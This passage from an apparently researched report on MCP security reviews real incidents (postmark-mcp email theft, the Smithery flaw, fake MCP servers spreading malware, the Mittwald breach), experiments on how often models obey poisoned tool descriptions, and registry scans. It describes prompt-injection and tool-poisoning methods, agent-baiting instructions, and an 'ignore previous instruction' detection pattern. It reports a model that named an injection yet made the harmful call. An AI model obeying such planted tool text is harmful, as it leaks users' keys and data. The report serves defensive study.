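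Nobody has established how much mail the publisher received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and it's hard to reconcile with ThaiCERT's figure of about 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared. At 1,500 downloads a week, the package would have reached that total in little more than a week.

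Some of those downloads were probably harmless versions, and others may have been automated. If 30 organisations used the harmful version instead of 300, Koi's method would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* presents the daily estimate as a total, although it adds that the real number is unknown and may be smaller. Postmark said the package stole users' emails, but neither Postmark nor Koi identified a victim.

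### The flaw at Smithery

Smithery was a registry that also hosted MCP servers for their developers. On 10 June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian discovered a way to break into it by submitting their own server.

Each submission included a settings file that named the folder Smithery should build the server from. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the developer's own project. The researchers entered two dots, which mean "the folder one level up", and obtained the home folder of the account that built the servers. That folder contained a login token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used.

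Smithery needed this token to store finished servers, but the token also let its holder run commands on the machines themselves. It covered 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers. To show the danger, the researchers recorded the traffic reaching one server and found a request containing an API key for the Brave search service. An API key works like a password that one program uses to log in to another. The researchers didn't say whether this key belonged to a real customer.

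GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished its fix on 15 June, but the public didn't learn of the problem until GitGuardian published its account on 15 October.

GitGuardian mentions no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, but doesn't explain who looked for such evidence, what records they had or how long the flaw had existed. An attacker could have reached 3,243 apps, though possibly no customers lost anything.

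Replacing Smithery's own token did not cancel customers' keys, so any that had been stolen might still have worked. GitGuardian noted that most MCP servers log in to outside services with fixed keys, which often stay valid for a long time.

### What a model adds to a malicious package

The postmark-mcp server was an npm package, and its extra line would have worked equally well in an email library unrelated to AI. Attackers also continue to compromise ordinary packages. Trend Micro describes attacks in 2026 on npm and on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. In one, attackers used stolen npm credentials to take over a package belonging to Bitwarden, a password manager. In another, attackers got the elementary-data project's release system to publish a malicious version on PyPI. The project's own system signed that version, so checking the signature wouldn't have exposed it.

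These attackers wanted the same things that a malicious local MCP server can steal, including SSH keys, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They also needed less time than the publisher of postmark-mcp, who released 15 harmless versions first, because they took over packages that people already trusted.

Ordinary programs call their libraries hundreds of times a day without anyone checking. Assistants use MCP servers the same way, so this does not make the servers different, although Koi argues that it does.

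A better reason to treat them differently is that a malicious server can use prompt injection as well as run code. GitGuardian pointed out that someone in control of Smithery's servers could have injected prompts through the results the servers returned.

The model also selects what data to send, based on what the user asked, whereas a programmer can usually read a program's code to learn what it passes to a library. After a theft, the user may have to search through months of conversations, if the host kept them, to work out what the attacker received.

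### Fake servers in 2026

Early in 2026, the security company Straiker found a malicious copy of an MCP server in legitimate registries. The original server gave assistants access to health data from the Oura Ring, a wearable tracker. The copy installed StealC, a program that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The attackers who cloned the Oura MCP project spent months setting up fake GitHub accounts to make their copy look trustworthy, according to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*. Their copy was malicious from the start, whereas the publisher of postmark-mcp provided an honest service before releasing a harmful update.

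Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a much larger campaign, called FakeGit, that spread the same kinds of malware. Island, which makes a web browser for companies, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or "AI skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent uses to do a task. These appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues.

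As part of the campaign, the attackers wrote instructions for agents to read, so an assistant searching for a tool might find a fake one and recommend it to its user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the first program, SmartLoader, gave the attackers lasting access to a computer, through which they could install other programs such as StealC.

Island counted more than 14 million downloads across the campaign. Blake (2026) cautions in *FakeGit Malware* that these are download events, not infected computers. The total also includes downloads from about 6,800 repositories that didn't pose as AI tools.

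Better evidence of financial loss came at the end of the year. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), published on 3 December, summarises an investigation by the security company Apiiro. Two MCP servers on GitHub were presented as tools for checking whether traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster qualified for giveaways. On Windows, they installed one program that stole data and another that monitored the clipboard. When a user copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, the second program replaced it with one of 23 addresses built into the malware.

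Once the victim had copied the project from GitHub and connected it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor, starting the server was enough to run hidden code alongside its main program. In Apiiro's test, this code fetched the malware about 18 seconds after the server started, before the agent had called any tool, so a request to approve a tool call would have come too late. The attack relied only on the access that a local server normally has to the user's computer, not on a flaw in the agents or an attempt to deceive a model.

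The attackers concentrated on deceiving people searching GitHub. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and one of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of them. Of 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts. A bot wrote nearly all the code changes, which made the projects look active. Because users copied the code straight from GitHub, tools that scan npm or PyPI packages would have missed it.

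The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This total counts money actually received, so it is firmer than Koi's estimate of stolen emails, but it doesn't measure what users of the MCP servers lost. Apiiro linked the operation to an earlier malware campaign on GitHub, so some of the money may have come from people who never installed either server. The total also leaves out whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords and from three other wallets that they apparently emptied. Apiiro published no victim count.

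### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German web host used mainly by web agencies, had an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. Glama's *Mittwald MCP Server* lists 116 tools for this. In autumn 2026 an intruder used a flaw in the server to break into 56 customer projects, by Mittwald's count.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's timeline. The intruder first tested the flaw on 21 October, while much of the industry was dealing with a serious bug in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. Over the following days he behaved like an ordinary customer and opened test accounts. On 27 October he opened another account and used the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual activity eight days later, on 4 November, and switched off the MCP server. It brought in outside investigators,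 informed the authorities and published an account of the breach on 7 November.

The intruder stole session tokens, which keep users logged in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could open, without a password or second login step. Mittwald cancelled all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It found no sign that anyone had published customers' data. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), the company is telling affected customers individually whether the intruder copied files, databases or mailboxes. The amount of stolen data isn't public.

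The server had an OAuth login, according to Glama's listing. A survey that checked only for OAuth, such as Padilla's, would probably have counted it as protected.

Mittwald hasn't explained the flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that it was unclear whether the fault lay in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five flaws in the official TypeScript SDK. The MCP project had announced them on 20 October, the day before the intruder's first test, and one of them could send one client's responses to another. Nobody has shown that Mittwald's server had any of these flaws, though the timing is suggestive.

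Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the intruder used AI tools, because some steps came only seconds apart. Ordinary scripts can work that fast, and when asked, Mittwald couldn't say clearly which the intruder had used. A second attack, on the night before 12 November, came through the company's website instead of the MCP server. On 13 November the MCP server was still offline, and Mittwald hadn't published the detailed report it had promised for that week.

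### Why the list of known cases is short

Published lists of MCP incidents overstate the number of incidents by counting demonstrations. AuthZed's timeline, for example, includes the GitHub demonstration and describes the leaked salary as breached data, although it came from the researchers' test account. UpGuard's list presents the Supabase demonstration as something that happened to a real development team. Few cases remain when such entries are excluded.

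Victims may not know they were affected. Asana and Mittwald could identify the customers at risk because they ran the servers themselves, but postmark-mcp ran on its users' own systems, and nobody had a comparable list of them. It is plausible that victims didn't notice, because the NSA found that many MCP setups keep few logs or none, and because the published accounts credit security researchers or the companies running the servers, not users, with discovering these cases.

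Companies may not disclose breaches they know about. European law generally requires them to report breaches of personal data to a regulator, but not always to the public, and a stolen API key or piece of source code may not count as personal data. Asana planned to give its full report only to those who requested it, and Smithery's flaw became public because the researchers who found it wrote about it.

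The third possibility is that criminals seldom attacked MCP users in 2025. They could already reach more people through popular npm packages, and malicious code works more reliably than instructions that a model may ignore. The thefts by postmark-mcp and the fake cryptocurrency tools needed only code. Criminals may have had little use for prompt injection, or they may have used it in ways that left fewer traces, since an instruction in a deleted support ticket is much harder to find than a line of code that a scanner can detect copying every email.

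Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by placing fake API keys in accounts connected to agents and monitoring for attempts to use them. This would reveal theft even where the victim kept no logs. If researchers placed keys in thousands of accounts across many kinds of company and nobody tried to use them for a year, that would be good evidence that attacks were rare.

Comparing companies would help test the other two explanations. If companies with complete logs discovered many more incidents than similar companies without them, poor logging would be hiding cases. If confidential surveys or a new reporting requirement revealed many incidents that companies already knew about, the problem would be a lack of disclosure.

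In June 2025, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) collected 17,845 likely MCP server projects and had an AI model review the code of each one. A review like this can find malicious servers, but it can't establish whether anyone ran them, and it misses attacks that pass through legitimate servers.

*Shared Context* (Pollock, May 2026) showed that a misconfigured MCP server had exposed a private equity firm's business data. The researchers could establish that the data was accessible, but they would need the server's access records to learn whether anyone else had read it first.

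## Experiments on how often models obey poisoned tools

From the summer of 2025, researchers moved beyond single demonstrations and ran poisoned-tool attacks hundreds or thousands of times to measure how often they succeeded. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the attacker's aim. Published rates for individual models range from under 1% to more than 80%, and the same model can score very differently in different tests.

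### How a test works

Most of these tests follow the same plan:

1. The researchers choose some MCP servers and list their tools, such as ones that read files or send email.
2. They add another tool and put harmful instructions in its description or other metadata.
3. They give the model an ordinary task, such as creating a file.
4. A scoring rule decides whether the attack worked. It may examine the call the model writes, what happens when the tool runs, or a second model's opinion of the outcome.
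5. They run the same task without the harmful text. This clean baseline shows what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

Researchers often report attack success rates without subtracting how often models make the same mistake when no tool is poisoned. For example, if a model sends private data to the wrong server in 62 of 200 poisoned runs and 12 of 200 clean ones, the attack success rate is 31%, but the harmful text accounts for only 25 percentage points of it. Mistakes in clean runs are common enough to study separately, and *MCPHunt* (2026) measures how agents carry sensitive data from one server to another with no attacker involved.

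A clean baseline also shows whether the model can do the task at all. A model that never manages to call a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless as an agent.

### MCPTox and the models of 2025

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues published *MCPTox*, the first large test of tool poisoning. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, used language models to draft poisoned descriptions for them, and checked the results by hand. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. The team tested 16 models, four of them both with and without "reasoning" (working through a problem in writing before answering), for a total of 20 settings.

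Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack changed one detail of a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of a message, and worked 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that used a fake background tool to prompt a separate harmful call worked 26.7% of the time.

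In mid-2025, the models almost never recognised a poisoned tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the harmful text and continued with the user's task.

The scoring rule counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the researchers recorded a failure, even though the tool's description may well have misled the model. Nearly a fifth of the failed attacks ended this way.

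In another respect, the test favored the attacker. The tools came from real servers, but the researchers only added the poisoned description to the model's instructions and recorded the call it wrote. They didn't check whether the call would have worked or whether any data would have left the machine, and no user was there to refuse it. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores reflect 2025 and are a poor guide to current risk.

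### Were stronger models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Most of the evidence comes from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, which they tested at four sizes:

| Model | Attack success rate without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
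| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size. Size had no such clear effect. The second-smallest model was the least vulnerable, and the largest was less vulnerable than the second-largest. Comparisons between companies don't support the general claim either. Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, had a rate of 70.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, had a rate of 34.3%.

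Some weak models may also have looked safe because they were bad at using tools. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from their rates, which reduces this problem, but a model can still make a valid call that is wrong. A baseline without attacks would have shown how often each model completed the user's task.

### Fixed attacks and improved ones

*MCPTox* acknowledges that its attacks were generic. A real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with implicit poisoning, in which the model never calls the poisoned tool but its description leads the model to misuse a legitimate one. The study took 548 such cases from *MCPTox* and used software to rewrite the harmful text over several rounds, with feedback from test models.

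The rewriting helped the attacks much more against some models than others. The attack success rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% for o1-mini, but only from 66.0% to 66.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper's most prominent example is GPT-3.5-turbo, which went from 48.2% to 84.2%. The 48.2% figure is hard to accept because *MCPTox* reported at most 6.8% for the same model on the same type of attack. The two papers share two authors, but neither paper explains the difference.

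A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack was badly suited to the test, rather than that the model is resistant. Wang and colleagues took harmful instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. These worked 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for *MCPTox*.

### Newer models

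In the most recent large test, run from 22 to 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026) tried 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks (code libraries for building agents), a total of 9,720 combinations. They let the tools run, planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to detect whether the secret reached it.

Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the successes varied in seriousness. The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful cases, or about 2.8% of all valid runs. Counting just these would understate the danger, because in about half of the successful cases the model sent its call to a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker who controlled that server would have received whatever the call contained.

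Claude Fable 5 obeyed the poisoned descriptions in 0.4% of valid runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs, or 42%, whereas every model in *MCPTox* had refused less than 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

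Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates than its Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) and Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), but Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tests a related protocol for web browsers, found that attacks relying on the wording of a description were mostly less effective against newer models, while several others worked about as well as before.

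Shaikh and Montaruli took their attacks from published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar examples. A model that has learned to recognize well-known attacks could still comply with an unfamiliar one.

We found no published test of poisoned tool descriptions on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so we do not know how well the leading models of late 2026 resist this attack. The July test also leaves out Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 24 July, the day the test ended.

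### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.5 looked fairly resistant in the July test, with an attack success rate of 12.4%, but the rate was 67.5% in Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues' *COPEX* (2026), published in October. Some of *COPEX*'s 25 types of attack tamper with the network connection, where the model can't see them. But the success rate was still 61.8% for attacks that came through servers and tools, so the hidden attacks don't explain the gap.

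The scoring may explain part of it. Birhan and colleagues scored ten types of attack with fixed rules and the other fifteen with a language model as judge. When they scored six attacks both ways, the two methods gave different rates. The choice of attacks probably matters too, as it did for Qwen3-8b.

DeepSeek-R1 shows an even larger gap, with 70.9% in *MCPTox* and 3.6% in the July test. It may have resisted the newer attacks, or it may have failed to carry them out because it was bad at using tools in that set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did their tasks without poisoning, so their data can't show which explanation is right. Rates from separate tests are best not compared. Within one test, the ranking of models is more informative than the exact percentages.

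### The application around the model

People use models through applications, which can hide a harmful tool call, warn about it or block it. Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven applications in November 2025 for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Besides the file-reading attack described earlier, they tried to make each application log the user's activity, show a misleading link and run a downloaded script.

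| Application | Model | Reading files | Logging activity | Misleading link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
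| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven were partial (the attack succeeded in part or with a warning) and five were unsafe (the attack fully succeeded).

Huang and colleagues argue that the application matters more than the model, because the same model gave different results in different applications. Their results don't support this well. Only three applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and each got three safe results and one partial. All five unsafe results came from Cursor and Cline, which used more than one model, so the models may explain part of the difference.

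Some of the verdicts also have little to do with resisting a poisoned description. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text-only terminal, which the researchers found could not display such a link. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script "when explicitly instructed", which suggests the researchers directly asked them to run it.

The choice of framework made little difference on average in the July 2026 test. Nine of the 12 frameworks had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions for harmful text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block some of the attacks. The framework mattered more for particular models. For example, the rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks with similar overall rates.

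Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP SDK replied that the host should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain replied that its library was meant to pass on a server's information unchanged. Each position is reasonable alone, but together they leave much of the protection to the model.

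A framework could catch some of these attacks by scanning descriptions when a tool is first added. A simple scanner written for the study caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions.

Frameworks also lack the approval windows of a finished application, and the automated tests have no user who could refuse a tool call. A watchful user would stop some attacks, but the developers in Anthropic's study of permission requests seldom refused dangerous commands, so adding a user might not lower the rates by much.

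### The 78.3% figure

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), a press article from November 2026, reported a higher figure. According to the article, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected five MCP servers to one agent and measured an attack success rate of 78.3%. The article's link for this figure leads to the website of another security company, Cycode.

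The figure almost certainly comes from Maloyan and Namiot (2026), whose *Breaking the Protocol* gives the same number for the same set-up. They cite Unit 42 only on "sampling", a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model.

In the experiment, an attacker already controlled one of the connected servers. The attack success rate was 47.8% when that server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. These rates show how far an attack can spread once a malicious server is connected, not how likely someone with only honest servers is to be attacked.

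Maloyan and Namiot put the harmful text in documents, tool results and sampling requests, not in tool descriptions, so their experiment doesn't measure tool poisoning. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and they don't say how many runs are behind each figure.

Maloyan and Namiot also connected equivalent tools directly, without MCP, a useful comparison that most other papers lack. The overall rate was 52.8% with MCP and 26.4% without it, but these totals aren't quite comparable because the MCP figure includes sampling attacks, which have no equivalent without the protocol. They tested harmful text in tool results both ways, and the rate was 52.1% with MCP and 28.4% without it.

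They attribute the increase to MCP's lack of barriers between servers. That is a good explanation for attacks that spread from one server to another, but it explains less clearly why the same text in a tool's result should work almost twice as often. If other researchers replicate the increase with current models, it will weaken Willison's argument that the danger has little to do with the protocol.

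### What a 5% rate means for a user

Even if a model rarely obeys poisoned tool descriptions, repeated exposure can make at least one successful attack likely. Suppose a model obeys them 5% of the time, and a user's agent encounters them 20 times. If the exposures are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

But the exposures probably aren't independent. A 5% rate could mean that every harmful text works one time in 20, or that one text in 20 always works and the others never do. In the second case, a user who meets the same text 20 times has a 5% risk, not the 64% they would have if the exposures were independent.

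Test results suggest that whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the particular text and model. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. If every attempt had an independent 22.9% chance of success, only about 65% would have matched.

Tests with repeated attempts show the same pattern for prompt injection in general. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. If the attempts were independent, the rate with ten would be about 25%. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With independent attempts, the second figure would have been almost 100%.

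The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who improves the text after each failure may become more likely to succeed. None of these tests measures how often people encounter a poisoned tool, which depends on how many real servers carry such text and how many people install them.

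## Scans of server code, registries and live servers

Two studies from 2025 measured the share of public MCP servers with poisoned tool descriptions, and their results differ by a factor of about 200. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reported suspicious descriptions in 18 of the 67,057 servers collected, or about 0.03%. Much of the gap comes from how many servers each team actually tested and what its software counted as poisoning.

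### Four hits among 73 servers

In March 2025, Hasan and colleagues gathered 1,899 open-source servers from Anthropic's own list and from GitHub projects that used the MCP SDKs. They dropped every project with fewer than ten stars to exclude toy projects, which left 583. The abstract gives the size of the study as 1,899, but all the security results come from those 583 or a smaller sample.

They ran SonarQube, a common program that checks source code for known kinds of mistakes, on the 583 servers. It flagged 42 of them (7.2%), half of which had exposed credentials, such as an OpenAI key or a GitHub token left in public code.

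Some of these flaws had little to do with MCP. The five projects with more than five flaws each were all larger applications that had added MCP as an extra feature, and 85% of their flaws were in deployment configuration files. SonarQube found no flaws in the 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products.

Tool poisoning was harder to test for because the researchers' scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, needs a running server, and many servers won't start without credentials and other software. They therefore picked 83 servers at random and got the scanner to work on 73. It flagged tool poisoning in four of those, or 5.5%.

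With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if all four flags were correct. This range is too wide to support the researchers' conclusion that tool poisoning was more common than exposed credentials, which they found in 3.6% of servers. They call the cases "potential" tool poisoning in their results but drop the word "potential" in the abstract. *AgentBound* (2025), a paper on restricting what agents can do, is more careful than most in citing the figure, because it mentions the 73 servers.

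The scanner also missed problems because it read only the tool descriptions. While setting up servers by hand, Hasan and colleagues noticed one for Apple Notes that needed access to the user's entire disk, and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. The scanner flagged neither. In the tests for *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), it caught only four of 120 deliberately malicious servers. Some of the 120 were harmful because of their code, which the scanner did not read.

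### What the 18 descriptions contained

Li and Gao collected servers from six registries in June and July 2025, but they searched for bad descriptions in only four: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP. Some projects in those four no longer existed, had no tools or had code that the software couldn't read, so it extracted tools from only 31,058 listings. The 18 cases are therefore about 0.06% of the listings searched, twice the rate calculated from the headline numbers. The registries overlap, so the same server may appear more than once in both numbers.

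Their detector searched for variations on "ignore previous instruction", built from lists of synonyms for each word, and for labels such as "important" or "attention" in the angle brackets that programmers use to mark up text. It would have caught Invariant Labs' fake addition tool, which used such a label, but not a description that contained neither signal and told the model to send all email to a different address.

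Li and Gao read the 18 suspicious descriptions and found that most belonged to demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five seemed to be accidents. For example, the developer of an email server had used an "important" label to tell the model to mark messages as handled after listing them. Cursor could run the wrong tool if another server had one with the same name, because it ran whichever came first in its list. Li and Gao didn't identify any of the descriptions as an attack on real users.

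### Different definitions of poisoning

Two studies from 2026 widen the range further. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, obtained source code for 14,353 of them and found no poisoned descriptions. Padilla tested live servers a month earlier and recorded tool poisoning on 47 of 414.

| Study | Servers searched for poisoning | Method | Flagged | Rate |
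|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 with at least ten stars | mcp-scan | 4 | 5.5% |
| Li and Gao | 31,058 listings in four registries | Key phrases and attention labels | 18 | 0.06% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Key phrases, and tests for changing tool lists | 47 | 11.4% |
| Kraishan | 4,238 code repositories with readable tool definitions | Key phrases, with exceptions for harmless uses | 0 | 0% |

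Padilla's rate is high partly because his definition is broad. His software requested each server's tools, requested them again 30 seconds later or after calling one of them, and recorded a rug pull if the tools had changed without a notification. An honest developer who added a tool and forgot to send the notification would count as a poisoner. Padilla checked by hand only the findings that his software scored as most reliable, and he warns that its counts are estimates.

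Kraishan found no overt poisoning, but his software could detect it only in tool definitions, which it extracted from only 4,238 repositories. He calculates that the true rate is at most 0.027%, based on 14,353 servers. With 4,238 instead, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%.

If 2% of Li and Gao's listings had contained poisoned descriptions, there would have been about 620 of them, and their search would have missed 97%. This is possible because a keyword search is easy to evade, but false alarms are a simpler explanation for at least some of Hasan and colleagues' four cases. AppSec Santa (2026), a website that reviews security tools, ran two scanners on 33 servers in April 2026. Pattern rules produced 27 alerts, of which only six were genuine concerns. At a similar error rate, only about one of the four cases would be real.

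Obvious poisoning of the kind researchers demonstrated in April 2025 was therefore probably very rare in public listings. The scans can't establish how common subtler versions were, and they would have missed a remote server that showed a poisoned description only to chosen victims.

### False alarms and missed flaws

Rates for ordinary software flaws vary just as much. One such flaw is command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on a server. Enkrypt AI, a security company, reported a rate of 28% for it. Padilla's software flagged it on 9% of live servers. Kraishan's flagged it on 1.06% of servers in the official registry, a figure he then cut to 0.18%.

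He made that cut after reading 42 of the scanner's findings for each of seven kinds of flaw and judging whether they were real. Only seven of the 42 command injection findings were real, so he multiplied 1.06% by one-sixth. The scanner was much more accurate on code that left a server open to the network without a login, where 30 of the 42 findings were real. Correcting for false findings lowered the rate for that flaw from 9.6% to 6.8% and the share of servers with any high-severity flaw from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

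Kraishan judged only 42 findings, and did so alone, but few other studies report this kind of check for each flaw. Li and Gao checked 41 of the 833 servers they had flagged as vulnerable, and confirmed 37. They counted a flaw as real if input to a tool could reach a dangerous operation unchecked. If the same accuracy holds for the rest, about 750 of the 31,058 listings, or 2.4%, had such a flaw. All 41 came from mcp.so, so the accuracy could differ in the other three registries.

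Other scanners seem to be much less accurate. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The scanners often disagreed with each other, and fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers sampled and checked by hand were correct. Their collection of 113,927 servers also contained only 64,611 different ones. If copies are more or less likely than originals to have flaws, including them distorts the measured rate of flaws.

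Language models produce false alarms too. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent built on Google's Gemini to examine the code of about 19,000 servers, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed the obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked 2,287 of these and accepted only 438, or 19%. Claude may have rejected some real flaws, but the first count could still be far too high.

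Scanners also miss flaws, which is harder to measure. Kraishan read 120 files in which his scanner had found nothing and found real problems in two. At that miss rate of 1.7%, which he treats as small, about 4,000 of the unflagged files in his census of almost 249,000 would contain a missed flaw. The scanner produced only 4,719 findings, including the false ones. Two files are too few for a reliable estimate, but the census could have missed more real flaws than it found.

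### Servers that change under the same name

A scan also goes out of date when somebody replaces the server behind a listing. Li and Gao found 1,379 listings with dead links. In 212 cases, the developer's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register the old account name and publish a different server at the same address. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one unless somebody else registers the old name. Li and Gao didn't report that anyone had hijacked a listing in either way.

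They also found nine GitHub tokens in the example settings on mcp.so, five of which still worked. Some developers had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own tokens. A thief could have used one to rewrite the developer's genuine server.

Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or network address at some point. He classes 40.6% as having changed "silently", meaning their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

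The "silent" changes are less alarming than the word implies, because most of these servers had only changed the description in their registry entry, and the comparison counts any change of wording, even a corrected typo. Among all servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, which suggests that many developers published an entry, noticed a mistake and fixed it the same day. The entry's description is also separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The registry doesn't record those, so the census can't show how many of them changed.

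More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) changed their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, for instance to a new cloud provider. But a user's client gets no warning of the change, and neither the client nor the registry can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity flaw. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of careless development. Code size may also explain part of the link, since larger projects had more flaws and this comparison doesn't adjust for size.

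Users can't easily avoid risky servers by choosing popular or verified ones. In the census, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a high-severity finding, compared with 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but the rate rose and fell across the tenths in between. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, found that those with a verification badge had nearly as many security issues on average as those without.

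### Live servers without a login

Source code doesn't show how an operator has set up a server. The operator may have switched off a good login system, or put a server with no login behind a company's own access controls. Researchers have to contact running servers to find out.

In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Knostic didn't test the other 1,743 this way.

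Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested far more. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, to find 28,715 possible servers, and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. They confirmed 7,973 live servers and sorted them by the login they required:

| Login | Servers | Share |
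|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

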